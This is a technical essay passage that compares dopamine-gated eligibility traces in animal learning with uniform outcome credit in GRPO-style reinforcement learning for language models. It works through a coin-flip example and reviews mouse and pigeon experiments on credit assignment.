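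Dopamine signals may be less uniform than the simplest models assume. Parker and colleagues (2016), in *Reward and choice encoding in terminals of midbrain dopamine neurons depends on striatal target*, recorded from dopamine fibres in mice choosing between two levers. Fibres in the lower striatum responded more strongly to rewards and reward-predicting cues, while fibres in the dorsomedial striatum responded more strongly when the mouse chose the lever on the side opposite the recording. If plasticity follows these signals, the same trial could change synapses differently in different regions. That would narrow the structural problem from the whole striatum to one part of it, but thousands of synapses within that part would still receive much the same signal.

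### Gradients through earlier positions

In a language model, the score of a late token also depends on computations the network made much earlier in the text. Most language models are transformers, which compute a list of numbers at each position and use a mechanism called attention to bring in numbers from earlier positions. Backpropagation follows these links backward when it computes a token's score. The score of token 900 therefore includes the effect that the weights had at position 20, if position 900 used what the network computed there.

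Suppose the model writes "let x = 7" near the start and uses this value correctly 880 tokens later. If the answer earns a positive advantage, the later token's score changes both how the network retrieves the value and how it represents the value where it first appeared. A trace model of one synapse has no direct equivalent, because the trace records only what happened at that synapse, while the trainer can recompute the network's earlier activity from the stored text.

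This route doesn't give credit for the decision to write "let x = 7". The model sampled those tokens, and backpropagation treats them as fixed text when it computes the score of token 900. They can become more likely through their own scores, which the rule multiplies by the same advantage as every other token's score, or through incidental changes to shared weights. Attention thus helps assign credit for how the network used its earlier text, but it doesn't identify which earlier choices were good.

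A transformer also uses the same weights at every position, so the scores of a useful substitution and a line of filler are summed for each weight and can reinforce or partly cancel each other. In the mouse, the lever push and the head turn involve largely different synapses, so they leave largely separate traces.

### Moving the reward signal earlier

A learner can keep a longer trace or shorten the delay that the trace has to cover. Temporal-difference learning shortens the delay, and a learner can combine it with a trace. The *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity* review notes that dopamine cells in macaques respond to stimuli that predict a reward as well as to the reward itself.

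In one example, the mouse pushes the lever, a light comes on one second later, and water arrives nine seconds after that. With a time constant of 1 s, only 0.005 per cent of the lever synapse's trace is left when the water comes. But once the mouse has learned that the light predicts water, its expected reward might jump from 0.2 to 0.8 when the light comes on, producing a temporal-difference error of +0.6 while 37 per cent of the trace remains. The weight then rises by 0.37 × 0.6 = 0.22, and the trace has to last only one second instead of ten.

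The mouse first has to learn what the light means, and the nine seconds between the light and the water are too long for the trace. A prediction can spread back across this gap in small steps if the brain can tell one moment from the next, for instance by the animal's position or a sense of elapsed time. The light also has to depend on the push. If it came on at random, the dopamine burst would strengthen whatever the mouse had just done. Under these conditions, learned predictions could explain how animals learn across delays of up to a minute when the trace in the accumbens lasts only about a second.

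The formula that combines predictions with a trace replaces the single reward signal at the end with an error at every step:

$$\Delta w = \alpha\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t\,z_t$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the temporal-difference error across step $t$. Collecting all the terms that contain one token's score shows how much credit that token gets:

$$\delta_t + \beta\,\delta_{t+1} + \beta^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

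This sum is generalized advantage estimation, which PPO normally uses to compute a token's advantage from its critic. *GRPO-λ* (Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two arrangements of the terms are equal, with $\beta$ equal to the discount $\gamma$ times a setting called $\lambda$. *Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR* (Mou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to updates that reuse old answers, provided there is no clipping. It also compares PPO in this form with Kimura and Kobayashi's method.

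GRPO fits the same formula if its prediction stays at the group's mean reward, $b$, until the answer is finished. Every error before the last token is then zero, and the error at the last token is $R - b$. With $\beta = 1$, each token gets that full error.

Suppose that in the 2,000-token answer, token 900 completes the substitution that raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.7, token 880 helps to set it up, and $\beta$ is 0.99. If a critic detects the change, token 880 gets 0.99²⁰ × 0.4 = 0.33 in credit from the error at token 900. If the prediction instead stays at 0.3 until the end, the only error is +0.7 at token 2,000, and token 880 gets less than 0.00001. A fading trace is therefore a poor match for a learner without a predictor. Such a learner first gets information about success at the end, so its trace has to fade very slowly or not at all to reach the early tokens.

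A critic helps only to the extent that its predictions are accurate. A small $\beta$ makes the learner rely on changes in the prediction soon after each step, while a $\beta$ near 1 gives more weight to the actual outcome. Kimura and Kobayashi found that a learner with a trace could reach a fairly good policy even with a critic too inaccurate for conventional methods, but an accurate critic made learning much faster. They tested this on two control problems, including pole balancing, both far simpler than writing a proof.

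An accurate critic is hard to train for a language model. Parthasarathi and colleagues explain that the critic must make a prediction at every token but learns from a single score at the end. The policy has also been trained extensively before reinforcement learning begins, so the critic starts far behind it. The critic also takes up a lot of memory. GRPO avoids these problems by predicting only the reward for the prompt, but that prediction can be badly wrong once the model has started its answer.

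Parthasarathi and colleagues try to limit this error by arguing that the prompt's value can exceed a partial answer's value by no more than the probability that the model would already have finished. But this can't hold for every partial answer. If a model that solves a problem half the time makes a mistake it can't recover from in its first sentence, its chance of success falls from 0.5 to 0, although it had almost no chance of finishing that early. The prompt's value can therefore be a poor baseline from the first few tokens on.

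Their own method adds a trace to GRPO without adding a critic, and it uses $\lambda$ differently from the formula at the start of this section. It applies the whole answer's advantage at every token instead of once at the end, so ordinary GRPO corresponds to $\lambda = 0$. With a single reward signal at the end, ordinary GRPO corresponds to $\beta = 1$.

| Term | Dopamine-gated trace | Uniform outcome credit |
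|---|---|---|
| Decay factor | Below 1; the trace often lasts about a second or a few seconds | 1; no fading within an answer |
| Record of activity | Usually a coincidence of firing; an approximate score in some models | Exact score of each chosen token |
| Reward signal | Dopamine relative to its normal level, with some differences between regions | One advantage per answer |
| Source of structural credit | Local activity, and possibly feedback to particular cells | Backpropagation through the whole network |
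| Access to earlier events | Only what remains at the synapse | The full stored text, including links through attention |
| Timing of the reward signal | At the reward, or earlier at a cue that predicts it | After the last token |

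## What does each rule strengthen when only one step mattered?

After a single reward, both rules strengthen whatever the learner did, including steps that made no difference. The useful step becomes stronger than the others only over many trials, and a small invented task shows how many.

Suppose a learner makes 1,000 choices in a row, each a fair coin flip between heads and tails. Only one choice affects the reward, which is 1 if that choice comes up heads and 0 if it comes up tails. The learner doesn't know which choice it is. The task and its arithmetic are original to this report.

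At first, each choice has its own weight, and raising that weight makes heads more likely. Heads counts as 1 and tails as 0. In Williams's formula, the score is this value minus the firing probability of 0.5, so heads scores +0.5 and tails scores −0.5. The learner earns the reward half the time, so the baseline is 0.5 and the reward signal is always +0.5 or −0.5.

### One trial and a hundred trials

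Suppose the decisive flip comes up heads. Uniform credit adds 0.5 × 0.5 = +0.25 to the weight of every choice that came up heads. It adds 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25 to the weight of every choice that came up tails, which makes tails more likely. The learner is now more likely to repeat each of the 1,000 choices, by the same amount.

If the decisive flip comes up tails on the next trial, its score and the reward signal are both −0.5, and their product is again +0.25. The decisive flip's weight therefore rises by 0.25 on every trial. An irrelevant flip matches the reward only by chance, so its weight rises or falls by 0.25 at random.

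After 100 trials, the decisive weight has risen by 25. The random changes at an irrelevant weight mostly cancel, leaving a typical total of 0.25 × √100 = 2.5 in either direction. The largest of the 999 irrelevant totals would usually be about 8 or 9, well below 25. With only ten trials, the learner could easily mistake an irrelevant choice for the decisive one, because on average about one of the 999 irrelevant flips matches the reward in all ten.

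These totals assume a learning rate of 1 and a learner that collects all its trials before updating any weights, so the flips stay fair throughout. If each weight is the log-odds of heads (the natural logarithm of the probability of heads divided by the probability of tails), a weight of 2.5 means a 92 per cent chance of heads. A typical irrelevant choice would therefore become strongly biased even though it had no effect on the outcome. With a learning rate of 0.1, the decisive choice would reach 92 per cent, and a typical irrelevant one would reach only 56 per cent, in favour of either heads or tails.

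Nothing corrects these accidental preferences, because the average change at an irrelevant weight is zero whatever its current value. On average, uniform credit strengthens only what mattered, but any one learner keeps some habits it picked up by luck. Smaller weight updates over more trials keep these habits weak.

### When all the choices share a weight

A language model uses the same weights to choose every token, so noise from one position can hide the signal from another. The extreme case is a single weight that sets the chance of heads for all 1,000 flips. On each trial, the decisive flip still contributes +0.25 to this weight. The random contributions now all go to the same weight too, and their typical total is 0.25 × √1,000 = 7.9. (This counts the decisive flip as noise too, which makes almost no difference.) The signal-to-noise ratio is 0.25/7.9, or about 0.032 per trial.

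The signal grows in proportion to the number of trials, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number. The two become equal after about 1,000 trials, compared with one trial when the weights were separate.

A single reward can even move the shared weight in the wrong direction. Suppose the decisive flip comes up heads, but the whole trial has 480 heads and 520 tails. The scores sum to −20, and the weight falls by 10. Heads becomes less likely at every flip, including the decisive one, even though heads on that flip produced the reward.

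Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, found a similar reversal in language models. They compared each token's probability before and after single GRPO updates. Nearly half the tokens moved in the opposite direction from the one their answer's advantage would suggest. To a first approximation, the change in token $j$'s log-probability is proportional to

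$$A_j\,\lVert s_j\rVert^2 + \sum_{k\neq j} A_k\,\langle s_j, s_k\rangle$$

The first term is the token's own push. The second adds the pushes from all other tokens in the batch, each scaled by the overlap between its score $s_k$ and $s_j$. This overlap is large mainly when the model chose the same token in both places and neither choice was close to certain. A word in a correct answer can therefore become less likely if it also appeared in several wrong ones.

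The noise also grows with the length of the answer. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, splits the variance of an update into one term for each of the $T$ tokens and a covariance for each of the $T(T-1)/2$ pairs. He notes that the variance could grow with the square of the length if every covariance were positive.

However, this worst case can't happen with a reward of 0 or 1. A token's score averages zero whatever text came before it, so the scores of different tokens are uncorrelated. Multiplying their sum by 0 or 1 either removes it or leaves it unchanged, so the variance grows no faster than the length, as long as the scores stay about the same size. In the coin-flip task, doubling the number of flips to 2,000 doubles the number of trials needed.

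### What a fading trace gains and loses

A fading trace reduces the noise by forgetting most of the earlier choices. Suppose the shared weight keeps a trace with a decay factor of 0.99 and the decisive flip comes $k$ steps before the end. Its contribution shrinks to $0.25 \times 0.99^k$. The noise shrinks too, to

$$0.25\sqrt{1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \dots} \approx 0.25\sqrt{50} \approx 1.77$$

That is less than a quarter of the noise under uniform credit. Whether the exchange pays depends on the distance:

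| Rule | Decisive step | Signal per trial | Noise per trial | Ratio | Trials until signal equals noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform credit | Anywhere | 0.25 | 7.9 | 0.032 | 1,000 |
| Trace, decay 0.99 | 20 steps back | 0.20 | 1.77 | 0.115 | 75 |
| Trace, decay 0.99 | 100 steps back | 0.092 | 1.77 | 0.052 | 375 |
| Trace, decay 0.99 | 300 steps back | 0.012 | 1.77 | 0.007 | 21,000 |
| Trace, decay 0.99 | 500 steps back | 0.0016 | 1.77 | 0.0009 | 1.2 million |

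The two rules perform equally well when the decisive flip comes about 150 steps before the end, where $0.99^k$ equals √(50/1,000), or 0.22. If the flip were equally likely to be anywhere, the trace would do better only 15 per cent of the time. When it did worse, it could need more than a thousand times as many trials as uniform credit.

A different decay factor would move the break-even point, but fading never helps if the decisive flip is in the first half of the trial. Slight fading weakens the noise about as much as it weakens a signal from the average position, 500 steps back. It weakens an earlier signal more than it weakens the noise, and stronger fading makes this worse.

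If a synapse's trace has a time constant of 1 second, a decay factor of 0.99 corresponds to steps of 10 milliseconds. The 1,000 steps would then take 10 seconds, and the break-even point would be about 1.5 seconds before the reward. That decay suits an animal whose useful actions are usually rewarded within about a second, but the decisive step in a mathematical answer could easily be hundreds of tokens from the end.

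In these examples, the fading trace eventually learns the right answer. But it can fail permanently when an early choice and a late one move the shared weight in opposite directions. Suppose heads at a flip 500 steps back earns 1, and tails at a flip 20 steps back earns 0.2. The weight should rise, because always choosing heads earns 1 and always choosing tails earns 0.2. Uniform credit moves it by 0.25 − 0.05 = +0.20 on average. The trace moves it by 0.0016 − 0.041, or about −0.04, so it learns to choose tails.

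With more trials, the trace would only converge more closely on the wrong answer. Baxter and Bartlett accepted this bias in GPOMDP in return for less variance. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, argues from this kind of trade-off that extra computation can reduce variance but not bias, so simple unbiased methods should gain the most from scale.

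### A record that doesn't average to zero

So far, each choice has left a score that averages zero. Suppose a simple Hebbian synapse instead records the choice itself, as 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Each choice again has its own weight, and the learner doesn't subtract a baseline from the reward. An irrelevant flip comes up heads on a rewarded trial a quarter of the time, so its weight grows by 0.25 per trial on average. The decisive flip comes up heads half the time and is rewarded whenever it does, so its weight grows by 0.5. The irrelevant choices therefore drift towards heads half as fast as the decisive one.

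The rule does worse if tails earns the reward. Heads at the decisive flip is then never rewarded, so its weight doesn't change. The other 999 weights still rise by 0.25 per trial, so the learner acquires 999 useless habits and never learns to choose tails at the decisive flip.

Frémaux, Sprekeler and Gerstner (2010), in *Functional Requirements for Reward-Modulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity*, derived the general result. If $S$ is the reward signal and $e$ the trace, the average weight change is

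$$\langle \Delta w\rangle = \text{Cov}(S, e) + \langle S\rangle\langle e\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote averages over trials. The covariance measures whether the trace tends to be larger when the reward is larger, and only this part reflects what the cell contributed. The second part is called the unsupervised bias because it moves the weight in the same direction whatever the cell did to earn the reward. For the raw record without a baseline, the bias is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 at every weight. The covariance is 0.25 at the decisive weight when heads earns the reward, −0.25 when tails does, and zero at every other weight.

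The bias disappears if either average is zero. A learner can subtract the baseline from the reward or the expected choice from the record:

| Record | Baseline | Average change, decisive | Average change, irrelevant | Typical random variation, irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw choice | None | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Raw choice | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Score | None | 0.25 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Score | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

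Doing both also reduces the noise. Frémaux and colleagues show that the baseline that minimizes noise is the mean reward plus a correction that depends on whether larger traces tend to occur with larger rewards. The correction is zero in the coin-flip task because every score has the same size.

Simulations tested both kinds of record. Five cells received the same pattern of input spikes for one second and had to fire in a target pattern. At the end of each trial, every synapse received one signal based on the average match across all five cells. One rule, R-STDP, multiplied an ordinary STDP trace by this signal. The other, R-max, used a score that subtracts the cell's expected firing from its actual firing. The cells learned the task under both rules, even though the traces had a time constant of 0.5 s, so activity at the start of a trial counted only 14 per cent as much as activity at the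 end.

Frémaux and colleagues then added a constant to the signal, so that it no longer averaged zero. An offset of about a quarter of the signal's standard deviation was enough to stop R-STDP from learning. With an offset of −0.4 standard deviations, the cells performed worse than before training. A positive offset made them fire too early, as STDP would without any reward, and a negative offset made them fire too late, as reversed STDP would.

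R-max also did worse as the offset grew, but it recovered with a lower learning rate and 80,000 trials instead of 5,000. R-STDP didn't recover with the same changes because its problem was bias, which more trials can't average away.

A single running average of reward does not reliably protect R-STDP from bias when the animal has several tasks. Suppose task A earns 0.6 on average, task B earns 0.4, and the baseline is 0.5. The signal then averages +0.1 in task A and −0.1 in task B, so it is biased in both. In the simulations, a small difference like this grew until learning collapsed. With a separate baseline for each task, R-STDP learned at least 32 patterns at once. A single average also worked if training stayed on one task for 500 trials before switching.

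The brain would need a critic to supply these separate baselines, but it couldn't train the critic with R-STDP, because R-STDP needs the critic first. Frémaux and colleagues suggest that temporal-difference learning could train it. They also point out that a rule like R-max needs strengthening and weakening to cancel exactly for every unrewarded stimulus, and that nobody knows whether real synapses meet this condition.

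GRPO has both protections: exact scores and a separate baseline for each prompt.

The theory predicts that pairing leaves synapses unchanged when dopamine is at its normal level, at least in brain areas that learn from reward. Yagishita's experiments on single spines fit this, since pairing without dopamine had no lasting effect. Fisher's results in rats fit less well, because pairing alone slightly weakened synapses when the input came first. Kerr, Grayden and colleagues (2014), in *Coexistence of Reward and Unsupervised Learning During the Operant Conditioning*, note that earlier models of monkeys learning to raise the firing rates of single cells assumed that no learning happens without reward.

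### Karpathy's complaint

In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy objects to outcome rewards because they credit everything in a successful answer. He imagines a model that attempts a mathematics problem a hundred times and gets it right three times. Training then makes every token of those three attempts more likely, including any wrong turns the model took before it found the solution. He calls this "sucking supervision through a straw". A person, he says, would instead go back over the solution and work out which parts had gone well.

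Mishra and colleagues make the same point formally: GRPO can identify good answers, but not which tokens within an answer are good. That is true of a single answer, but the usual reply is that the average over many answers is still correct. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) states as a theorem that a reward for the whole response gives an unbiased estimate of unmeasured token-level rewards.

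The reply holds even for wrong turns. Suppose a model makes a certain mistake in half its answers, and solves the problem 30 per cent of the time with the mistake and 70 per cent without it. Out of 100 answers, 50 contain the mistake. Of these, 15 succeed and make the mistake more likely, while 35 fail and make it less likely, a net of 20 pushes against it. The 50 answers without the mistake add another net 20 against it, because 35 succeed and 15 fail. Each push is worth 0.25, so the total is −10. Karpathy is right that the 15 successful answers containing the mistake reinforce it, but the other 85 answers together outweigh them.

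Cheng and colleagues derive the same covariance for GRPO that Frémaux and colleagues found for synapses. As with shared openings, the update strengthens a feature only if it is more common in the good answers than in the bad ones. When they trained a model only on correct answers, the update mostly strengthened formatting and stock phrases. Adding the wrong answers shifted it towards words that carry the reasoning.

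In the coin-flip task, training only on successes is the same as using scores with no baseline. The average update is still correct, but its variance doubles, so the learner needs twice as many trials.

The reply depends on the training method being unbiased. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues test this with random rewards. If the reward has nothing to do with the answer, no change to the policy can raise the expected reward, so the true gradient is zero. Performance averaged over many training runs should then stay flat. A consistent rise or fall would mean that the method itself was biasing the updates, as clipping can.

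Karpathy's complaint is stronger as a point about how many trials the method needs. He anticipates the reply in the interview and calls the method "just noisy". Suppose a critic in the coin-flip task estimated the chance of success exactly after every flip. The estimate would jump from 0.5 to 1 or 0 at the decisive flip and stay the same at all the others, so only that flip would receive credit, and one trial would be enough to identify it. With a shared weight, uniform credit needs about 1,000 trials just to make the signal as large as the noise.

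Rare successes make the problem worse. If each of Karpathy's hundred attempts also contained 999 irrelevant coin flips, about 250 of those flips would come out the same way in all three correct answers. The 97 failures would do little to offset these coincidences, because each failure has a weight of only −0.03, compared with +0.97 for each success.

In practice, trainers use large batches. Cheng and colleagues generated 1,024 answers at a time and used 256 of them for each update. But they generated only eight answers to each problem, and different problems may depend on different steps. They also generated many continuations with and without individual tokens to estimate how much each one helped. The tokens that training had strengthened helped more than those it had weakened, in both good and bad answers. The gap grew with larger batches and more answers per problem, as expected if averaging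 separates useful tokens from useless ones. But the gap was only thousandths in the chance of success, so a single update separates them very weakly.

The method works surprisingly well given such weak sorting. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* reports that models often improve noticeably within ten training steps. It argues that this happens because a pre-trained model already has most of the required skills and so needs only a small change, and because the reward measures exactly what the trainers want to improve. The essay calls the single bit of reward "all signal", although according to a footnote the signal may be highly variable. In the coin-flip task, the reward matches the outcome exactly, and the variation arises because the rule spreads the reward over 999 choices that did not affect the outcome.

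## What do animals repeat after a burst of dopamine?

At first, mice repeat the action that produced the dopamine, movements that resemble it, and movements they happened to make a second or two earlier. With further bursts, most of the other movements fade and the action that produced the dopamine comes to dominate.

Tang, Paixao and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment*, studied this in mice that moved freely around a box about 40 centimetres square, with no lever and no food. A computer identified each movement as the mouse made it. Whenever the mouse performed one chosen action, the computer switched on a laser that made dopamine cells in the mouse's midbrain fire. Tang and colleagues could choose which action triggered dopamine and see what else changed.

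Each mouse wore a 1.8-gram motion sensor on its head. A program cut the readings into 0.3-second pieces and described each piece by posture, up-and-down movement, turning and overall acceleration. It then grouped similar pieces into about 35 actions per mouse, each a fragment of movement such as a left turn with the head down. To compare two actions, Tang and colleagues used the earth mover's distance, which measures how much shifting it takes to turn one set of readings into the other.

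The chosen action differed from mouse to mouse but always involved fast movement. Tang and colleagues avoided actions that a mouse already tended to repeat in quick succession. The computer triggered the laser 35 to 55 milliseconds after the action, and the flashes lasted 0.6 seconds. Fifteen mice had a light-sensitive channel in their dopamine cells, and ten control mice without the channel received the same light. In two test mice, the flashes raised dopamine about as much as a drop of sugar water did, though somewhat more in the upper part of the striatum.

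Unlike a natural reward, the laser makes the cells fire no matter how well the mouse has learned to expect it, so it largely bypasses the subtraction of expected reward in a prediction error.

### The target, its neighbours and the seconds before

The mice trained for an hour on each of three days. The original article gave 90 minutes for the last two days, but Tang, Paixao and colleagues (2024) corrected this to 60 in *Author Correction*. The target action became significantly more frequent after only 10 to 15 stimulations, and the control mice showed no such increase.

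The rest of the mouse's behaviour changed too. Tang and colleagues tracked 511 actions across the 15 mice, and 94 per cent of them followed one of three patterns:

- Actions that closely resembled the target mostly became more frequent and stayed that way.
- Moderately similar actions also became more frequent, but many of them later declined.
- Very different actions mostly became less frequent.

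Some of the decline was unavoidable because a mouse that spends more time on one action has less time for others. The computer mistook a similar action for the target only about once in 98,000 triggers, so these errors did not cause the rise in similar actions.

Tang and colleagues suggest that similar actions become more frequent because they use overlapping groups of striatal cells. If two actions share synapses, a burst that strengthens one also strengthens the other, much as a shared weight passed credit between coin flips. This explains why credit spreads but not why it later narrows. For credit to narrow, something has to weaken the similar actions that don't trigger a burst. A dip in dopamine after those actions could do this, but the experiment didn't test it, and Tang and colleagues leave the mechanism to future work.

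The mice could also switch to a new target. When Tang and colleagues made a very different action trigger the laser, the first stimulations briefly made the old target more frequent again. The old target then fell to its original frequency and the new one increased, again after a period in which similar actions became more frequent. When the laser instead fired at random moments, at about the rate the mouse had been triggering it, the new target became less frequent. It recovered once the laser followed it again, so the dopamine had to follow the action to keep it frequent.

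Actions that usually came shortly before the target in the period before training were also more likely to become more frequent. A statistical model that used both timing and similarity predicted these changes better than one that used either alone.

In a finer analysis, Tang and colleagues examined transitions between consecutive actions in 1.2-second windows. Transitions typical of the windows up to 1.2 seconds before the laser, or of the stimulation itself, became more frequent early in training, but those typical of the time afterwards did not. Tang and colleagues describe the effect as reaching back a few seconds, though in this analysis it was closer to one or two. Either figure is compatible with the window that experimenters found in slices of striatum.

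### Two actions in sequence

Tang and colleagues then trained 15 new mice on a harder rule. The laser fired only if the mouse performed one action, T1, and later another, T2. Any amount of time could pass between the two, and the mouse could do anything in the meantime. For each mouse, they chose two actions that it already performed with a typical gap of 2 to 10 seconds.

Fourteen of the 15 mice learned to perform the sequence often, but those that started with long gaps between T1 and T2 took more sessions. In these slow learners, T2 became distinct from similar actions first, while T1 was still mixed up with actions like it. The gap then shortened, and performance often jumped in a session where the typical gap fell below two to four seconds. The mice homed in on T1 only after this. When the gap was short from the start, the two actions became more precise at about the same time.

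A fading trace could produce this order. Suppose the trace has a time constant of 1 second and T2 comes at random moments, on average 10 seconds after T1. When the laser fires, the trace left by T1 averages 1/(1 + 10), or 9 per cent, of its original size. Most of that average comes from the few occasions when T2 follows almost at once. As the mouse learns T2 and performs it more often, the wait after T1 gets shorter, even if the mouse has learned nothing about T1. With an average wait of 3 seconds, the average remaining trace rises to 25 per cent, which makes T1 easier to credit.

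Uniform credit would strengthen both targets equally from the first burst, whatever the gap. But temporal-difference learning also works backwards from a reward, so the order alone doesn't show whether the mice relied on a fading trace or on learned predictions.

### Dopamine without a reward

Dopamine also rises and falls when an animal explores without receiving any reward. In *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward*, Markowitz, Gillis and colleagues (2023) measured it in the dorsolateral striatum, the upper outer part of the striatum, while 14 mice explored an empty arena in the dark. They recorded the mice with a 3D camera and used a machine-learning program to divide their behaviour into 37 common "syllables", such as a rear or a pause, with a median length of 0.4 seconds.

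Nearly every syllable came with a small pulse of dopamine, and its size varied each time. After an unusually large pulse, the mouse used that syllable more over the next several minutes. The size of the pulse had little relation to how often the mouse later used the syllables just before or after that one. The pulses were about as large as those from an unexpected chocolate chip, so the mice may have been rewarding their own movements.

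These measurements only show a correlation, so Markowitz and colleagues also used light to trigger dopamine release whenever a mouse performed a chosen syllable. They repeated this for six syllables in each mouse and matched the dopamine pulses to natural ones. The mice performed the chosen syllable more often, even in later sessions without the light. They also performed it faster after stimulation of only its fastest quarter of instances, and slower after stimulation of only the slowest quarter. Dopamine can therefore select among versions of one movement as well as among different movements.

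But only some of the mice learned. Those whose behaviour had followed their natural dopamine pulses most closely tended to learn best, which suggests that animals differ in how strongly dopamine affects them.

Long and Masmanidis point out that in such experiments, a burst of dopamine during a movement might drive the movement rather than teach the animal to repeat it. Markowitz's results favour teaching, at least for pulses of natural size, because these pulses didn't change the mouse's movement at the time and their effect on later behaviour outlasted the stimulation. Three-second stimulation did make the mice move faster, but it raised dopamine well above the levels seen during normal exploration.

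Markowitz and colleagues found that other syllables were unaffected, whereas Tang and colleagues found that credit spread to similar and preceding actions. Several differences between the experiments could matter. Tang's laser excited cells that supply both the upper and lower striatum, while Markowitz's light acted only on fibres in one part of the upper striatum and usually ended before the next syllable began. The spread that Tang and colleagues found was also partly temporary, so an average over a whole session could miss it.

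### Superstitious pigeons

If credit goes to whatever came just before a reward, an animal should sometimes pick up habits that have no effect on the reward. The classic evidence is Skinner's *"Superstition" in the Pigeon* (1948). He put hungry pigeons in a cage where food appeared at regular intervals, whatever the bird did. Six of the eight birds developed a distinct habit. One turned anticlockwise between deliveries, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads like pendulums.

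Skinner argued that each bird did more of whatever it happened to be doing when the food came. That behaviour was then more likely to come just before the next delivery, which strengthened it again. The coin-flip task had no such feedback loop. An irrelevant choice also gained weight there by luck, but its expected change on the next trial was still zero.

In *The "Superstition" Experiment* (1971), Staddon and Simmelhag repeated the procedure and recorded what the birds did during each second between food deliveries. Nearly all of them pecked in the last few seconds before food, whereas chance pairing should have given different birds different habits. The more varied behaviours, such as turning, came mainly earlier in the interval, too early for the food to have easily strengthened them.

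They also found that the pecking had replaced an earlier behaviour. At first the birds tended to have their heads in the feeder opening when the food came. If food simply strengthened whatever preceded it, this habit should have lasted. Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that food delivered at regular intervals brings out behaviour that the species already associates with food, along with other activities that fill the time when food is unlikely.

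Their evidence undermines Skinner's explanation of his pigeons, but it doesn't show that accidental credit never happens. Tang's experiment is a better test of whether it does, because the mice received no food and so feeding habits could not shape the result. The mice's early increase in actions that merely preceded the target looks like accidental credit, but continued training narrowed this increase instead of making it permanent. The laser depended on one action, so the mice had many chances to find out which movements were unnecessary, whereas Skinner's pigeons had no correct action to discover.

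Rewards can also make people more active without reinforcing any particular choice. In an experiment in *Reward-Guided Learning with and without Causal Attribution*, people's overall response rate was related both to how often they earned rewards and to how often they received rewards that their choices had not caused.

### Is the window fixed?

Yamaguchi and colleagues found the one-second window in awake mice that learned the task in one session, with 180 pairings of tone and water and 20 trials with the tone alone. The mice began to lick in anticipation after about 40 trials.

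In earlier work that they cite, animals typically tolerated delays of 1 to 3 seconds for licking or lever pressing, and 10 to 60 seconds for approach behaviour. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) also trained mice with their heads held in place, and the mice learned to expect sugar water three seconds after a quarter-second tone ended.

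The spacing of the rewards may explain the difference. Yamaguchi's tones came every 15 to 21 seconds, while in Jeong's version the interval varied randomly up to 99 seconds. Jeong's mice may also have had more training, so the comparison proves little by itself. But reward spacing is central to a rival theory that Jeong and colleagues proposed in the same paper.

### Looking back from the reward

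In this theory, which Jeong and colleagues call adjusted net contingency for causal relations (ANCCR), an animal that receives a reward looks back at what came before it. If a tone comes before rewards more often than chance would explain, the animal treats the tone as a likely cause. In this model, dopamine marks an event whose cause is worth learning, rather than signaling a prediction error.

The backward question, how often the tone precedes a reward, can have a very different answer from the forward one. Suppose a mouse hears 100 tones and gets 10 rewards, each after a tone. Looking back, every reward had a tone before it, so $p(\text{tone} \mid \text{reward}) = 1$. Looking forward, a tone brings a reward only one time in ten. The animal can get from one to the other by Bayes' rule:

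$$p(\text{reward} \mid \text{tone}) = p(\text{tone} \mid \text{reward}) \times \frac{p(\text{reward})}{p(\text{tone})} = 1 \times \frac{10}{100} = 0.1$$

The model still needs a memory of recent events, but *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* explains that this memory fades more slowly when rewards are further apart. A fixed trace with a 1 s time constant fades at the same rate whether the last reward came ten seconds or ten minutes ago.

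Jeong and colleagues ran 11 tests in which they expected ANCCR and temporal-difference learning to give different predictions. In one, mice that had never tasted sugar water in an experiment received drops at random moments, 12 seconds apart on average. A prediction error should be largest for the first few drops and then shrink a little as the mouse learns that sugar arrives in this place. Instead, the dopamine response grew with experience in every mouse. It was also larger after a longer wait, whereas the researchers expected a prediction error to be larger after a shorter one.

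In another test, researchers stopped giving the mice sugar water after the tone. The mice soon stopped licking, but the tone still triggered dopamine. If the dopamine response measured how much reward the mouse now expected, it should have disappeared along with the licking. In ANCCR, the mouse still remembers that the tone came before past rewards, because it updates that memory only when it gets a reward.

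*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which artificial bursts of dopamine helped rats link a cue to the event that followed, but the cue itself did not gain value. A burst may therefore teach an animal that one event follows another without making it seek out the earlier event.

### Ten times the wait, a tenth of the trials

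ANCCR also predicts how fast animals learn. The model uses Bayes' rule to combine two quantities, how often the tone comes before a reward and how common rewards are compared with tones. The rule works only if both cover the same stretch of the past. The animal can update the second continuously but the first only when a reward arrives, so if rewards are ten times rarer, each one must count ten times as much.

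In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested this in thirsty mice, which heard a quarter-second tone and received sugar water about a second later. The groups waited different lengths of time between trials. The middle columns of this table give the average number of pairings before the mice showed learning and the approximate training time. The last column gives the training time each group would have needed if it had learned as much per pairing as the 60-second group.

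| Wait between trials | Pairings to learn | Approximate training time | Time if every pairing counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 176 | 88 min | 47 min |
| 60 s | 94 | 94 min | 94 min |
| 300 s | 16.7 | 84 min | 7.8 h |
| 600 s | 8.8 | 88 min | 15.7 h |
| 3,600 s | 3.6 | 3.6 h | 94 h |

When trials were 30 to 600 seconds apart, the training time hardly changed, although the number of pairings differed twentyfold. The rule failed when trials were an hour apart, and the mice needed 3.6 pairings instead of the predicted 1.3.

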